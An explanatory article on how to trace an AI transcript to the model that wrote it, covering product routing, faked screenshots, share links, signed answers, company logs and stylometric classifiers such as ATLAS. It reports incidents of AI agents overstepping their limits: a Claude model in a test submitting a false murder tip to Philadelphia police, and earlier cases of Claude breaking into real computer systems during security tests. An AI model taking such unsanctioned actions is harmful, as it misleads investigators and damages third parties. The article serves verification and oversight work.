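# Attributing a transcript to the model that produced it

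## What does it mean to trace a transcript to a model?

A transcript is a record of an exchange with an AI system, or of an AI agent's actions. It may be pasted text, a screenshot, a log or a share link, which opens a conversation that a user chose to publish on the AI company's website. People post transcripts online as evidence of how a named model behaves, such as flattering its users or threatening one of them. Attribution means naming the source of a transcript. Often the only evidence for that source is the poster's claim, which can be false, as with the faked screenshots of Google's AI Overviews (the AI-written summaries above its search results) that spread in 2024.

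### How a model produces text

A large language model writes one token (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time. The model uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the computation again. Suppose a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.94 and "Sydney" 0.06 after the words "The capital of Australia is". About one user in seventeen will see "Sydney", and the rest of that answer will build on the mistake. A screenshot of that answer would be genuine, even though most people who asked the same question would get a different one.

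A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. At temperature zero, the same prompt often gives different text even though the software always takes the most likely token. The AI company Thinking Machines, in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), gave an open-weight Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

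This happens because a server handles many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch changes with traffic. The batch size affects the order in which the chip adds up long lists of numbers. Because the chip rounds as it goes, a different order can give a slightly different total, and occasionally the difference is enough to swap the two most likely tokens. Thinking Machines got 1,000 identical answers by using routines that add in the same order whatever the batch size, but users of an ordinary commercial service don't control which routines the service runs.

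A transcript is therefore one draw out of a very large number of texts that the same model could have produced. Pang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Sourcing*, a survey of the field, write the process as a conditional probability. Leaving out the terms for training, it is

P(y | x, E, M)

where y is the text, x is what the user typed, E is any outside material the system supplied (a retrieved document, for instance) and M is the model. Tracing a finished text then means finding the M that makes y most probable. The difficulty is that x and E sit in the same expression. Someone looking at a stray screenshot sees part of x and usually nothing of E.

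### The model and the product around it

The "ChatGPT" and "Claude" apps on a phone are products that assemble an input, send it to a model and display what comes back. Much of that input never appears on the screen. It can include notes the product has kept from earlier chats (its "memory"), web search results, and standing instructions the user wrote months ago.

It also usually includes a system prompt, a set of instructions from the company that precedes the conversation. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, Claude's apps put one at the start of every conversation, but the company's updates to it do not apply to the API, which programmers use to reach the same models. The same question can therefore come with different instructions depending on whether it is sent through the app or the API.

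The product's name is also not enough to identify the model that answered. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* explains that in late October 2026 the model depended on the user's subscription and on a slider for thinking time. If a user reached a usage limit, the conversation might continue with another model. The slider's fastest setting is labelled "Instant", and OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu* warns that the model behind that label can change. Some products also contain a router, which decides which model handles each request. In mid-2026 ChatGPT's Instant setting could pass a question to a slower reasoning model, and OpenAI told users that the screen might not show this when the reasoning was brief. The news site The Decoder reported that many users had found the routing opaque from its launch.

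Even a full model name can cover more than one model. On 6 August 2026 OpenAI changed the GPT-5.6 Sol used in ChatGPT's ordinary Chat mode but not the one used in Work and Codex, its modes for longer tasks and for programming. *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the new version gives more focused answers with tighter formatting, and these are habits by which a reader might hope to recognise a model. *OpenAI lanza una versión de GPT-6.2 Sol optimizada para conversaciones cotidianas* (Europa Press, 2026) reports that in November OpenAI released a version of GPT-6.2 Sol for everyday conversation in the Chat tab.

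The date matters too. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) record at least five changes to ChatGPT's text models between 22 September and 26 October, and the 7 October change gave paying and non-paying users different models. The claim "ChatGPT said this" may therefore not identify a single model. To be checkable, it would need to give the model, the date, the mode and the instructions in force.

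### Four levels, and the list of suspects

A transcript can be attributed at four increasingly specific levels: human or AI, the lab, the model family, and the exact version. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested whether current AI models can name the source of a text at each level. For one of its texts, a complete answer would be that the writer was an AI, the lab was Anthropic, the family was Claude Opus, and the version was Claude Opus 5.5. Researchers define "family" differently. *Who's Behind the Text?* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) counts every GPT model from GPT-3 to GPT-6 as one family, so a success at its "family" level is closer to naming the lab.

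How precisely a transcript must be attributed depends on the claim it is used to support. Knowing the lab is enough for a complaint that Anthropic's models are evasive. But a claim that Claude Opus 5.5 is worse than its predecessor requires knowing the exact version, and even good evidence of the lab doesn't identify the version.

Apart from these levels of precision, methods differ in which answers they can give. In closed-set attribution, the method chooses from a fixed list of candidates. ATLAS, a method by Ko and colleagues, scores a text against GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama and returns whichever scores highest. If the text is by Grok, xAI's model, ATLAS still returns one of those five names.

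A candidate can score highly even when the real author is not on the list. Suppose three candidates give a text log-probabilities of −410, −415 and −430, and nothing else favours any of them. The first makes the text about 148 times as probable as the second does, so if one of the three must be the author, the first has a probability of more than 99%. It would get the same result if the real author were missing from the list and gave the text −350, a much better fit, because the percentage only compares the listed candidates with one another and doesn't measure how well any of them fits.

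Open-set attribution allows for the possibility that none of the candidates is the source. *DNA* (2026), a method for tracing AI-generated images, is open-set only in its first stage, which either names a model family or declines to name one. The second stage always picks a known model within that family, so it attributes images from an unfamiliar model in the family to an older one. Recognizing that a model is unknown is harder when it belongs to a known family, and *DNA* mostly does not address this problem.

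Desai and colleagues set their AI detectors a task that was only partly open-set. They gave the detectors no list of candidates, but asked them to judge which AI language model wrote the text, which assumed an AI author. A detector is also unlikely to be able to name a release it has never come across, and the detectors often named an older model from the right lab. For a screenshot of unknown origin, the problem is fully open-set, because the author may be a model released last week, somebody's private modification of an open-weight model, or a person.

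### Where the evidence comes from

Some evidence is in the text itself. Models differ in wording, punctuation and layout, and the patterns that distinguish one model make up its stylistic fingerprint. A company can also add a watermark, a statistical signal in the choice of words that someone with the right key can detect. Pang and colleagues mainly divide methods into those that add a mark beforehand and those that work backwards from the finished text. A mark gives a more definite answer, but the company must have added it in advance. Working backwards requires nothing of the company and yields a probability.

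Metadata attached to the text, such as the time, the account, the model's name or a request number, can also identify a source when the wording can't, but it is easily lost. The Decoder reported that when OpenAI gave users more control over GPT-5's automatic routing, it also made ChatGPT show which model had written an answer, but only when the user held the cursor over the Regenerate button. An ordinary screenshot would not include the model's name.

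An investigator can also obtain new evidence by querying a model. *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* (2026) distinguishes this active fingerprinting, in which the investigator chooses the questions, from passive reading of existing outputs. Its example is LLMmap, a tool that uses answers to eight prepared questions to tell 42 model versions apart with over 95% accuracy. The method needs a live service to question, so it can identify the model a website runs today, but a different model may have produced a screenshot from last March.

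### Five kinds of wrong attribution

Five fictitious posts share the caption "The newest Claude Opus wrote this." In each, the caption is wrong or misleading for a different reason.

1. Nobody generated the text. A student opens a real conversation about pasta, uses the browser's developer tools to overwrite the answer with a recipe that calls for bleach, and takes a screenshot. The exchange in the picture never took place.

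2. A person wrote it while posing as an AI. On a forum for AI agents, a man logs in with his agent's password and posts a plan for agents to escape their owners. The post is real and so is its time stamp, but there was no model behind it.

3. Another model wrote it. A shop advertises an assistant "built on Claude", switches to a cheaper model without telling anyone, and the assistant insults a customer. The style may not give the switch away, since distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) can pass on the other's manner.

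4. Another version wrote it. A blogger reviewing the newest Claude Opus illustrates the review with a blunder in arithmetic, taken from a chat with an older Opus that she saved a year earlier.

5. The right model wrote it under hidden instructions. A user fills in the standing instructions with "Speak as a machine that resents its makers", opens a new chat, asks Claude how it feels about Anthropic, and posts only the question and the answer.

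In the first four cases, the caption names the wrong source, and good enough evidence about the source would correct it. Anthropic's records, if complete, would contain no bleach recipe and would show that the shop's assistant had sent its customer's question elsewhere. In the case of the resentful machine, the caption names the right lab, family and version, so a perfect attribution method would confirm the whole caption.

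The post still misleads, because readers will take it as evidence of how Claude answers when an ordinary person asks an ordinary question. In the notation of Pang and colleagues, attribution recovers the model M, while the readers' conclusion concerns the probability of the response y given M and an innocent prompt x. A resentful answer might be close to certain with the instruction in place, but occur in only one in a million conversations without it. The post does show that the model will play such a part on request, which is sometimes important to know.

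Better attribution will not close this gap, and some improvements widen it. Ko and colleagues treat the prompt and context as separate from the model's identity, and they train ATLAS to recognise a model's family regardless of either. In one test, they changed the subject matter and replaced the default system prompt with one that assigned a persona. ATLAS still picked the right family out of five for 98% of the texts. This consistency is useful for identifying models, but it also means that the result gives almost no information about the persona.

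Anyone can hide the instructions that led to a transcript. A user can ask for a short story in which an AI confesses to a crime, then crop the screenshot so that only the confession remains. Users can also leave out instructions without meaning to deceive, because they may have forgotten their own standing instructions or may never have seen the company's. Anthropic publishes one version of the core system prompt for each current model, which applies to some of the chats with web search turned off. Other chats, including all those with web search on, use versions that the company does not publish. Even a user who posts everything on the screen is therefore posting only part of what the model received.

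## What do screenshots, share links and company records prove?

A transcript usually passes from the company's server to the user's screen and then to a social network. The evidence that comes with it is stronger when fewer people could have altered it along the way. Anyone can change a screenshot. A user who creates a share link can't rewrite the model's answer but can leave out much of what led to it. A company's logs may contain the whole input, including the parts users never see, but outsiders can rarely read them.

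### Screenshots

In the early months of Microsoft's Bing chatbot and Google's Bard, the technology site MakeUseOf estimated that making a convincing fake screenshot takes five minutes and basic Photoshop skills. It showed a real ChatGPT exchange next to a fake one and advised readers to look for mismatched fonts and misplaced buttons.

That advice only works against people who edit the picture. Once a page has loaded, its text is on the user's own computer, and the browser's developer tools let the user click on a paragraph and type over it. The browser redraws the page with the new words in the right font and with the right line breaks. The change lasts only until the page is reloaded, but a screenshot taken before then accurately shows what was on the screen, so it contains no editing marks for an expert to find.

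A user can also mislead without altering anything, by cropping out the request, which is how the short story came to look like a confession. So a screenshot alone establishes very little about which model, if any, wrote the words in it. Most of its value as evidence comes from outside the image, such as the poster's record of honesty or strangers' reports of getting the same answer.

### The "Russian troll" that ran out of credit

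On 18 June 2024 an X account called hisvault.eth posted what looked like an error message. According to the news site Daily Dot, its "origin" field contained "RU", and its "prompt" field contained an order in Russian to argue in English on Twitter in support of the Trump administration. Judging by the message, the account's ChatGPT credits seemed to have expired. When another user joked that the FSB, Russia's security service, had forgotten to pay its AI bill, the account replied in the cheerful tone of a chatbot, as if someone had just topped up its credit.

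Some X users doubted the message the same day. Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2024) preserves a note, written by 13:37 UTC, which argued that the message could not have come from OpenAI's API because real errors have a different format. The note quoted this fragment:

{response:"ERR ChatGPT 4-o Credits Expired"}

The fragment imitates JSON, a standard format for exchanging data between programs. JSON requires double quotation marks around every field name, and "response" has none, so a program that reads JSON would reject the fragment. OpenAI called the model GPT-4o, and "ChatGPT 4-o" mixes up the names of the product and the model.

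Within three hours, another user objected in a note that Birdwatch Archive also holds. This user pointed out that nobody knew how the supposed bot reached GPT-4, and that a third-party tool might produce its own error messages. The objection is reasonable, because a program that uses OpenAI's models can catch an error from OpenAI and print whatever its programmer wrote instead, including broken JSON with the wrong model name. The faulty format is therefore evidence that the message didn't come directly from OpenAI's servers, but it doesn't rule out a badly written bot.

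OpenAI had better evidence because it could look at its customers' accounts. *Hoax*, a case study the company published in October 2024, reports that OpenAI's models had not generated the error message and that someone had apparently made it by hand. However, somebody had used an OpenAI account to write earlier posts for the same X account. In mid-June, this person had a model write short, combative replies to strangers on subjects from fantasy gaming and motorcycles to whether the world is flat. The main instruction was usually to be argumentative, with no consistent ideology. The activity probably came from the United States. OpenAI banned the account, and X suspended the one that had posted the message.

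So the X account had posted AI-written text, although the post that made it famous was fake. Another of its posts contained a word insulting a person's mental capacity, and OpenAI found that the model had not written that word. Someone, or some other program, had added it before posting. An outsider probably could not have discovered this from the post itself.

OpenAI published the two faults in the message, which anyone can check, but it did not publish the account records. Readers have to trust the company's search, and the company had an interest in the result. Showing that a model did not write something is also harder than showing that it did, because a search of one account would miss text that the same person generated with another. Even so, a hoax is the much more likely explanation, given the malformed message and an owner who already used the account to start arguments. The original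 post got five reposts, 14 quotes and three likes. Posts about it spread at least a thousand times further, and OpenAI's explanation came more than three months later.

### Traces in pasted text

Pasted text sometimes contains codes that readers aren't meant to see. When ChatGPT searches the web, for example, the model writes short codes that the app turns into clickable citations. If the conversion or the copying goes wrong, the codes remain in the text, and some of them include the string "oaicite". ChatGPT has also added a tracking label with its own name to the web links it supplies. These traces are specific to one company's product, so they can point to a lab, but they don't identify a model version. A tracking label may show only that a person found a link through ChatGPT and wrote the rest of the text themselves.

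Unusual characters are weaker evidence. In 2025 users noticed that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models sometimes put narrow no-break spaces, which look like ordinary spaces, into long answers. Some suspected a hidden watermark, but OpenAI attributed the characters to a quirk of training. French typesetting uses the same character before some punctuation marks, so software may also insert it into text that a person writes.

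The "Russian troll" message seems to have contained a character of this sort. In Birdwatch Archive's copy of the note, two Thai letters appear in place of the "o" in "4-o". A Cyrillic "o" looks just like a Latin one, but a computer stores it as two bytes, and software that mistakes those bytes for Thai text displays exactly these two letters. So whoever typed the "o" was probably using a Russian keyboard layout or copying from Russian text. That person could have been a Russian operator, an American hoaxer pasting Russian into a fake message, or a note-writer who retyped the quotation.

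The strength of this evidence depends on what the person presenting the text wants readers to believe. If a student hands in an essay as her own work and it contains ChatGPT's citation codes, the codes are strong evidence because she had every reason to remove them. The same codes are weaker evidence in a shocking transcript, because the person posting it wants readers to think that a model wrote it and can add the codes in a few seconds.

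### Model names and request numbers

A programmer who uses a model through an API receives each answer in a structured record, which usually also contains the model's name, an identifier for the reply and a count of the tokens used. The company's server also sends a request number. The name in the record can be more precise than the one the programmer asked for. In 2024, for example, a request for "gpt-4o" could return "gpt-4o-2024-08-06", which includes the release date of the version that answered. Attributing a transcript to an exact version requires this level of detail, which ChatGPT's own screen often doesn't provide.

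The record is still text on the programmer's computer, and the programmer can change the model name in it. The request number is more useful because the company may be able to look it up. If someone posts an abusive reply with its number, the company can check whether the number exists, which account sent the request and which model handled it. The company would detect an invented number this way, but a forger could attach a real number from a harmless request to an abusive reply. The account and model would then match, and the company could detect the swap only by comparing the reply with a stored copy of the original text. Companies delete much of this text after a set period, and some business customers arrange for it not to be stored.

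If a shop buys its "Claude" assistant from a reseller, the reseller's server produces the record that the shop receives, and it can put Claude's name there even if another model wrote the answer. This is a form of spoofing, which means making a text or service carry the marks of a model that did not produce it. Anthropic could confirm or deny the request number if the shop thought to ask.

### Share links

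A share link loads the text from the company's own server, so the poster can't alter it. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) relied on this in *Scheming in the wild*, a study of incidents that users reported on X, when they wrote that such links "cannot be doctored or faked". Their claim holds for the words of the model's answer, barring a security flaw in the company's website. The reader has to open the link, because a screenshot of a shared page is as easy to fake as any other screenshot, and should also check the address. OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* tells users to confirm that a link is on ChatGPT's own domain.

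But a share link can leave out much of the model's input. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Shared Links FAQ*, the share button at the top of a chat links to the whole conversation so far, while the button on a single response links only to that response. A single-response link can hide a request for fiction, just as a cropped screenshot can.

Even a link to the whole conversation leaves out some of what can influence the replies. People who open the link cannot see the user's standing instructions, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*. ChatGPT can also show its user a list of sources that influenced a personalised answer, such as saved memories and past chats. OpenAI leaves the memory sources out of shared links and warns that the list may be incomplete even for the user. A user who has told ChatGPT in the standing instructions to speak as a resentful machine can therefore share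 a complete, unaltered conversation in which it appears to become resentful for no reason.

Uploaded files can appear in a shared ChatGPT conversation, but Claude's public links leave out attached files, according to Anthropic's *Public links for shared chats*. The raw data Claude retrieves from connected tools, such as a company's database, also stays hidden, according to Anthropic's *Share and unshare chats*. Suppose a user attaches a script in which an AI begs not to be switched off, and asks Claude to read the last speech aloud. Someone who opens the link will see the request and the speech but not the script. These omissions protect users' private information, but they also make the links less useful as evidence.

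A shared conversation may also leave out discarded answers, since ChatGPT and Claude both let a user ask for a new answer to the same question. If a model gives a hostile reply once in 200 tries, a user who asks 200 times has about a 63% chance of getting at least one, and can then share the conversation with that reply in place. In their sharing guides, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic says whether readers can see discarded answers or earlier wordings of a question, or promises to show which model wrote a shared conversation. OpenAI mentions the model only for shared scheduled tasks, where the link may preserve it. A link is therefore good evidence of which lab's model wrote the conversation, but may give no evidence of which version.

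A shared page can also change or disappear. Both companies normally share a snapshot of the conversation, and the user can later update it or disable the link. With ChatGPT, deleting the original conversation or the account also removes the link. Copies other people have made survive, but most will be screenshots or pasted text, with the weaknesses already described. Having an independent archive save the page on the day it appears is safer than relying on the link alone.

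Some genuine incidents can't have a public link. OpenAI restricts links from business and university workspaces to members of the same workspace, and Anthropic doesn't let members of its Team and Enterprise plans create public links. A missing link is therefore weak evidence of forgery when the poster was using an AI system at work.

### Signed answers

If an AI company digitally signed its models' answers, readers could check a transcript even after the user had deleted the original.

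1. The company creates a pair of mathematically related keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key.
2. When a model finishes an answer, the server puts together a record containing the input, the answer, the time and the exact version of the model.
3. The server runs the record through a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short string. Changing one comma produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that give the same one.
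4. The server uses the private key to compute a signature from that string, and sends the signature to the user along with the record.
5. A reader who later receives a copy computes its hash and uses the public key to check that the signature matches. If anyone has altered a word of the answer or the name of the model, the check fails.

Signing the input too is harder, because the company may not want to publish its system prompt and the user may not want to reveal private files. Signing only the answer would keep both private, but a user could then hide a request to play a villain. The record could instead contain a separate hash of each hidden part, computed with random characters added so that nobody can guess the contents. Readers would then know that hidden instructions existed, and if the user released them later, readers could confirm that they were the original ones.

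A valid signature shows that someone with the company's private key signed that exact record. Readers still have to trust the company about which model ran. Hardware attestation reduces the need for that trust. Some data-centre processors contain a secret key, installed by the manufacturer, that can sign a hash of the software they have loaded. If that software also hashes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), a reader can compare the result with a published value. The reader then relies on the chip's manufacturer rather than on the AI company's word. This works best for open-weight models, because anyone can download the weights and compute the hash.

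The encrypted connection between a browser and a website doesn't prove to anyone else what the website sent, because the browser and the server protect the session's messages with the same secret keys. A user who has those keys could invent a reply and encrypt it exactly as the server would have. Systems such as TLSNotary avoid this problem by involving a third party during the connection, so that the user never holds all of the key material needed for a forgery.

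The best-known standard for signing media comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group that includes Adobe and Microsoft. The standard attaches a signed list of statements to a file, recording what produced it and how people have edited it, along with a hash of the contents. Pictures, videos and PDF files have room for this extra data, but a paragraph pasted into a social media post does not. Recent versions of the standard can encode the list in plain text as invisible characters. If somebody moves those characters to a different text, the hash no longer matches. But the characters are lost if a website strips out unusual characters, or if someone copies the text by retyping it or taking a screenshot.

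C2PA doesn't make screenshots reliable either. A phone can sign a photograph of a laptop screen, and the signature will show that the phone took the picture and that nobody has edited it since. But the laptop's owner may have typed over the original answer beforehand.

### Company logs

A company's logs can record the complete input and the exact model version. For an AI agent, they can also include each action it took. Anthropic used such records to trace a false tip about a murder.

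At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, the Philadelphia police's website for unsolved murders received a tip whose sender claimed to have seen a person "matching the description" near the scene. The web page contained no description of the killer. The sender had left the name and contact fields empty, according to *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), a post on the blog Bot Mutiny that quotes Anthropic at length. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that the tip went to spam and never reached homicide investigators.

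Anthropic identified the sender as Claude Haiku 4.5, which was working through an automated test. The log also supplied context that screenshots usually lack. Anthropic had given the model the task of "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". The instructions ruled out logging in, opening accounts, giving personal details, buying things and sending anything destructive, but they did not forbid submitting forms. Bot Mutiny quotes Anthropic's view that Claude appeared to be producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal. The company added that further analysis might change its view. This judgement about the model's behaviour is less certain than the finding that Haiku 4.5 sent the tip.

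The police had their own record. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they knew nothing about the incident until Anthropic told them, and then found the submission in the website's tip records. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) does not name the organisations involved, so the public identification of the website and the exact time came from the police. The attribution therefore rests on two records kept by separate organisations, one showing which model acted and the other showing what arrived. Anthropic was also admitting something embarrassing, which makes its statement easier to believe than OpenAI's denial in the "Russian troll" case, which suited OpenAI.

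But it took Anthropic 72 days to find the tip. According to ABC News, the company discovered it on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, and the police called the delay "unacceptable". The date of the warning is slightly uncertain, because Bot Mutiny quotes a note in Anthropic's report that gives it as 8 October.

The size of a company's logs helps explain how an incident can go unnoticed for so long. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an earlier search for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but the AI agent used to find the relevant transcripts had missed a set of them. Staff noticed the omission in August while assembling material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The missing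 set contained a fourth break-in, carried out in January by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found no other case as serious as the original four. Anthropic published this result on 9 September, 19 days before it discovered the police tip. The tip doesn't contradict the result, because Anthropic considers it much less serious than the break-ins, but it does suggest that a search for one kind of misconduct can miss other kinds.

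A person who wants to check a viral transcript is in a better position than Anthropic was, because they already have the text to search for. But only the company can run that search, and it may decline to do so or to publish the result. Bot Mutiny quotes a statement from Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, who welcomed Anthropic's disclosure but said it underscored the need for "independent, credible, third-party verification". If an open-weight model runs on someone's own computer, the company that released it has no log to search.

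## How can the wording of a text reveal which model wrote it?

When a transcript comes without a share link, a request number or a company's log, an investigator must rely on its wording. Scholars have long faced the same problem with anonymous books and essays, and they use a method called authorship attribution, which compares habits that writers keep whatever their subject. In the best-known case, the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace studied twelve of the *Federalist* essays of 1787–88, which both Alexander Hamilton and James Madison had claimed. They counted small, common words such as "upon", which Hamilton used about three times in every thousand words and Madison hardly used at all. For each word, they calculated how much more probable the count was under one man's habits than under the other's. Combining the results, they concluded in 1964 that Madison had very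 probably written all twelve.

Around 2020, researchers began to treat text generators as authors in the same way. TuringBench, a collection that Adaku Uchendu and colleagues released in 2021, contains news articles by people and by 19 generators, and the task is to name the source of each article. Its successor, OpenTuringBench (2025), uses seven newer open-weight models and varies the conditions, for example by asking for essays instead of news or by having a model rewrite its own articles. Models are easier to study than people in one respect, because a researcher can ask each of them for thousands of new texts on the same subjects. But a company can replace its model at any time, and the new one may write differently.

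### Training a classifier

The most direct method is to train a program on thousands of responses, each labelled with the model that wrote it. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) sent the same prompts to five chat models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Using the same prompts prevented the program from telling the models apart by the subjects they were asked about. The researchers used 10,000 responses from each model for training and another 1,000 for testing.

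The classifier has two parts. An embedding model called LLM2vec turns each text into a long list of numbers, and a final layer turns that list into five scores, one for each candidate model. During training, the software adjusts both parts slightly whenever the right model's score is too low. The finished classifier named the right model for 97.1% of the test responses, compared with 20% for guessing. Two embedding models from 2018 still reached about 91%, so the differences between the chat models weren't subtle.

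This kind of classifier doesn't show which features of a response identify the model, so Sun and colleagues removed different kinds of information from the responses and trained a new classifier on what was left each time.

| What the classifier received | Correct answers, five chat models |
| --- | --- |
| The full response | 97.1% |
| The words, without punctuation or formatting | 95.1% |
| The same words in random order | 88.9% |
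| The same letters in random order | 39.1% |
| The formatting, with all the text replaced by "xxx" | 73.1% |
| A paraphrase by another model | 91.4% |
| A Chinese translation by another model | 91.8% |
| A one-paragraph summary by another model | 58.1% |

Shuffling the words destroys the grammar and the argument, but it doesn't change how often each word occurs. The classifier's high accuracy on text shuffled this way therefore shows that word frequencies contain most of the information it needs. Claude, for example, used "the", "and", "to" and "of" much less often than the other four models. Shuffling the letters destroys the words too, and accuracy fell sharply because the five models used letters in almost identical proportions.

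The researchers used a simpler classifier that people can inspect to find the most revealing words. It gives every word and two-word phrase a weight for each model, adds up the weights of the phrases in a text, and picks the model with the highest total. It was right 85.5% of the time. The phrases that pointed most strongly to ChatGPT included "certainly", "such as" and "overall", while "here", "according to" and "based on" pointed to Claude. These phrases describe GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and such lists go out of date, so a "certainly" in a transcript from late 2026 is only weak evidence that an OpenAI model wrote it.

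The beginning of a response is especially informative. When the classifier received only the first token, it still identified the right chat model about half the time, because the models tended to start with different words. Accuracy rose as the classifier received more tokens and levelled off after about 256, which is roughly 200 English words. Cropping the start of a response out of a screenshot can therefore remove some of the best evidence about which model wrote it.

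In the formatting test, the classifier received only the positions of bold and italic text, headings, numbered lists, bullet points and code blocks in each response. ChatGPT tended to put the key point of each numbered item in bold, while Claude left many responses without any bold text or headings. On base models, which have not yet had the later training that turns a model into an assistant, the classifier did barely better than guessing. Base models mostly write plain text, so these layout habits probably come from the later training. Formatting often disappears when people paste a response into a social media post, but a classifier can still identify the model without it. When the researchers told four smaller open-weight models to write only in plain text, accuracy fell only from 96.3% to 91.4%.

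Sun and colleagues conclude from the paraphrases and translations that the meaning of a response matters more than its exact words. The evidence doesn't fully support this, because a paraphrase usually keeps the same points and examples in the same order, so the classifier may have used the response's organisation as well as its meaning. The summaries are a harder test because they lose much of that organisation, and accuracy on them was still nearly three times chance.

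A response contains several overlapping sets of clues, and a classifier that loses one set can use another. Word choice can therefore be enough to identify a model, as the result with shuffled words suggests, without being necessary, as the result with paraphrases suggests. Paraphrasing may still work as a disguise, because the researchers trained a new classifier on paraphrased responses, whereas an investigator usually has one trained on ordinary responses and doesn't know whether anyone has paraphrased the transcript.

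A classifier trained on the four open-weight models' answers to one set of prompts, mostly artificial dialogues, was still right 92.4% of the time on their answers to real users' messages, so it had learned more than the subjects of its training prompts. The temperature setting was hard to detect. Given responses that one Llama model had written at five temperatures, a classifier picked the right temperature only 37.9% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Models from the same family were also hard to tell apart. With four sizes of Qwen2.5, accuracy was 59.8%, against 25% for guessing.

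### Comparing probabilities

A classifier learns whatever separates the candidates in its training examples, and some of those differences may disappear with the next release. Another approach is to learn how each candidate writes and then work out which would be most likely to produce the text. Mosteller and Wallace did something close to this with "upon", and it matches Pang and colleagues' definition of tracing a finished text. It is hard to do with closed models because companies generally don't let outsiders look up the probability that a model gives to a text they choose.

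Some earlier methods used probabilities from models that were not among those suspected of writing the text. GPT-who (2024) uses an open-weight model to measure how unlikely each token of a text is, and how evenly the unlikely tokens are spread. Sniffer (2023) compares the probabilities that several open-weight models give to each word. Both pass these measurements to a small classifier.

ATLAS, the method by Ko and colleagues, instead trains an imitation of each candidate family.

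1. The researchers collected about 30,000 texts from one model in each of five families: GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Mistral Small and Llama 3 70B. All five received the same instructions, for instance to write a news article to fit a given headline. They had to write 90 to 220 words of continuous prose, with no lists, headings or introductory remarks, so ATLAS can't learn to rely on bullet points or on an opening "Certainly".
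2. They took one open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B, and left its weights unchanged. For each family they trained a small add-on, called an adapter, which makes Qwen better at predicting that family's texts. The five adapters share one component, and all the added parts together amount to about a third of one per cent of the model. Nothing in the training directly rewards telling the families apart.
3. To test a new text, the software runs it through Qwen once with each adapter. Each time, it records the probability of every token given the tokens before it. It doesn't need the prompt that led to the text.
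4. The software gives each family a score for every token by comparing its probability with those of its rivals.
5. It averages each family's scores over the whole text and names the family with the highest average.

If p(k) is the probability that a token has under family k, that family's score for the token is

r(k) = the product, over every rival j, of min( p(k) / p(j), 1 )^(1/T)

The "min" limits, or clips, each ratio to at most one. A family that gives the token a higher probability than any rival does therefore scores exactly one, however large its lead, and each rival that does better lowers the score. T, which Ko and colleagues call a temperature, controls how heavily the formula penalizes a family for predicting a token badly. It is unrelated to how the text was generated. The software calculates the scores for T = 1, 2, 4 and 8, and averages those results too.

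An invented example with two families, A and B, shows why the clipping matters. Suppose "the ferry reached Oban" appears in the middle of a story and each word is one token.

| Token | Probability under A | Probability under B | A's score at T = 1 | B's score at T = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| the | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.25 |
| ferry | 0.60 | 0.15 | 1 | 0.25 |
| reached | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.25 |
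| Oban | 0.00002 | 0.20 | 0.0001 | 1 |

Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.00000384 for A and 0.0006 for B. The phrase is about 156 times as probable under B, so B wins easily without clipping. But A predicted three of the four tokens better, and B wins only because of the name of a Scottish town, Oban. That could be an accident, since the user may have asked for a story set there and B's training texts may happen to have mentioned it.

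With clipping, A's average at T = 1 is 0.750 and B's is 0.438, so A wins. One badly predicted token can lower a family's total by at most one point before averaging. That is a quarter of the total here, but only a two-hundredth in a text of 200 tokens. If "Oban" had been equally improbable under both families, both would have scored one and the name would have made no difference. This partly makes up for the missing prompt, because a surprising name that the user supplied will often be surprising under every adapter.

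At T = 1, the method is close to a vote in which each token counts once. Higher values of T give more weight to the size of each difference. At T = 8, the ratio of 10,000 for "Oban" shrinks to about 3.2, while the ratios of 4 for the other tokens shrink to about 1.2, and B scores higher than A, 0.881 to 0.829. Averaged over all four values of T, A scores 0.777 and B scores 0.681, so ATLAS would attribute the text to A.

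In Ko and colleagues' tests, clipping raised accuracy by about five percentage points on texts from versions newer than those in the training data, and made little difference otherwise. But an extreme ratio is sometimes good evidence, and clipping weakens it. If only one family used a certain word, for example, that word would count no more than any other token that the family predicted best. The final scores aren't probabilities, so a score of 0.777 doesn't mean there is a 77.7% chance that A wrote the text. The scores also can't show how many times more probable the text is under A than under B.

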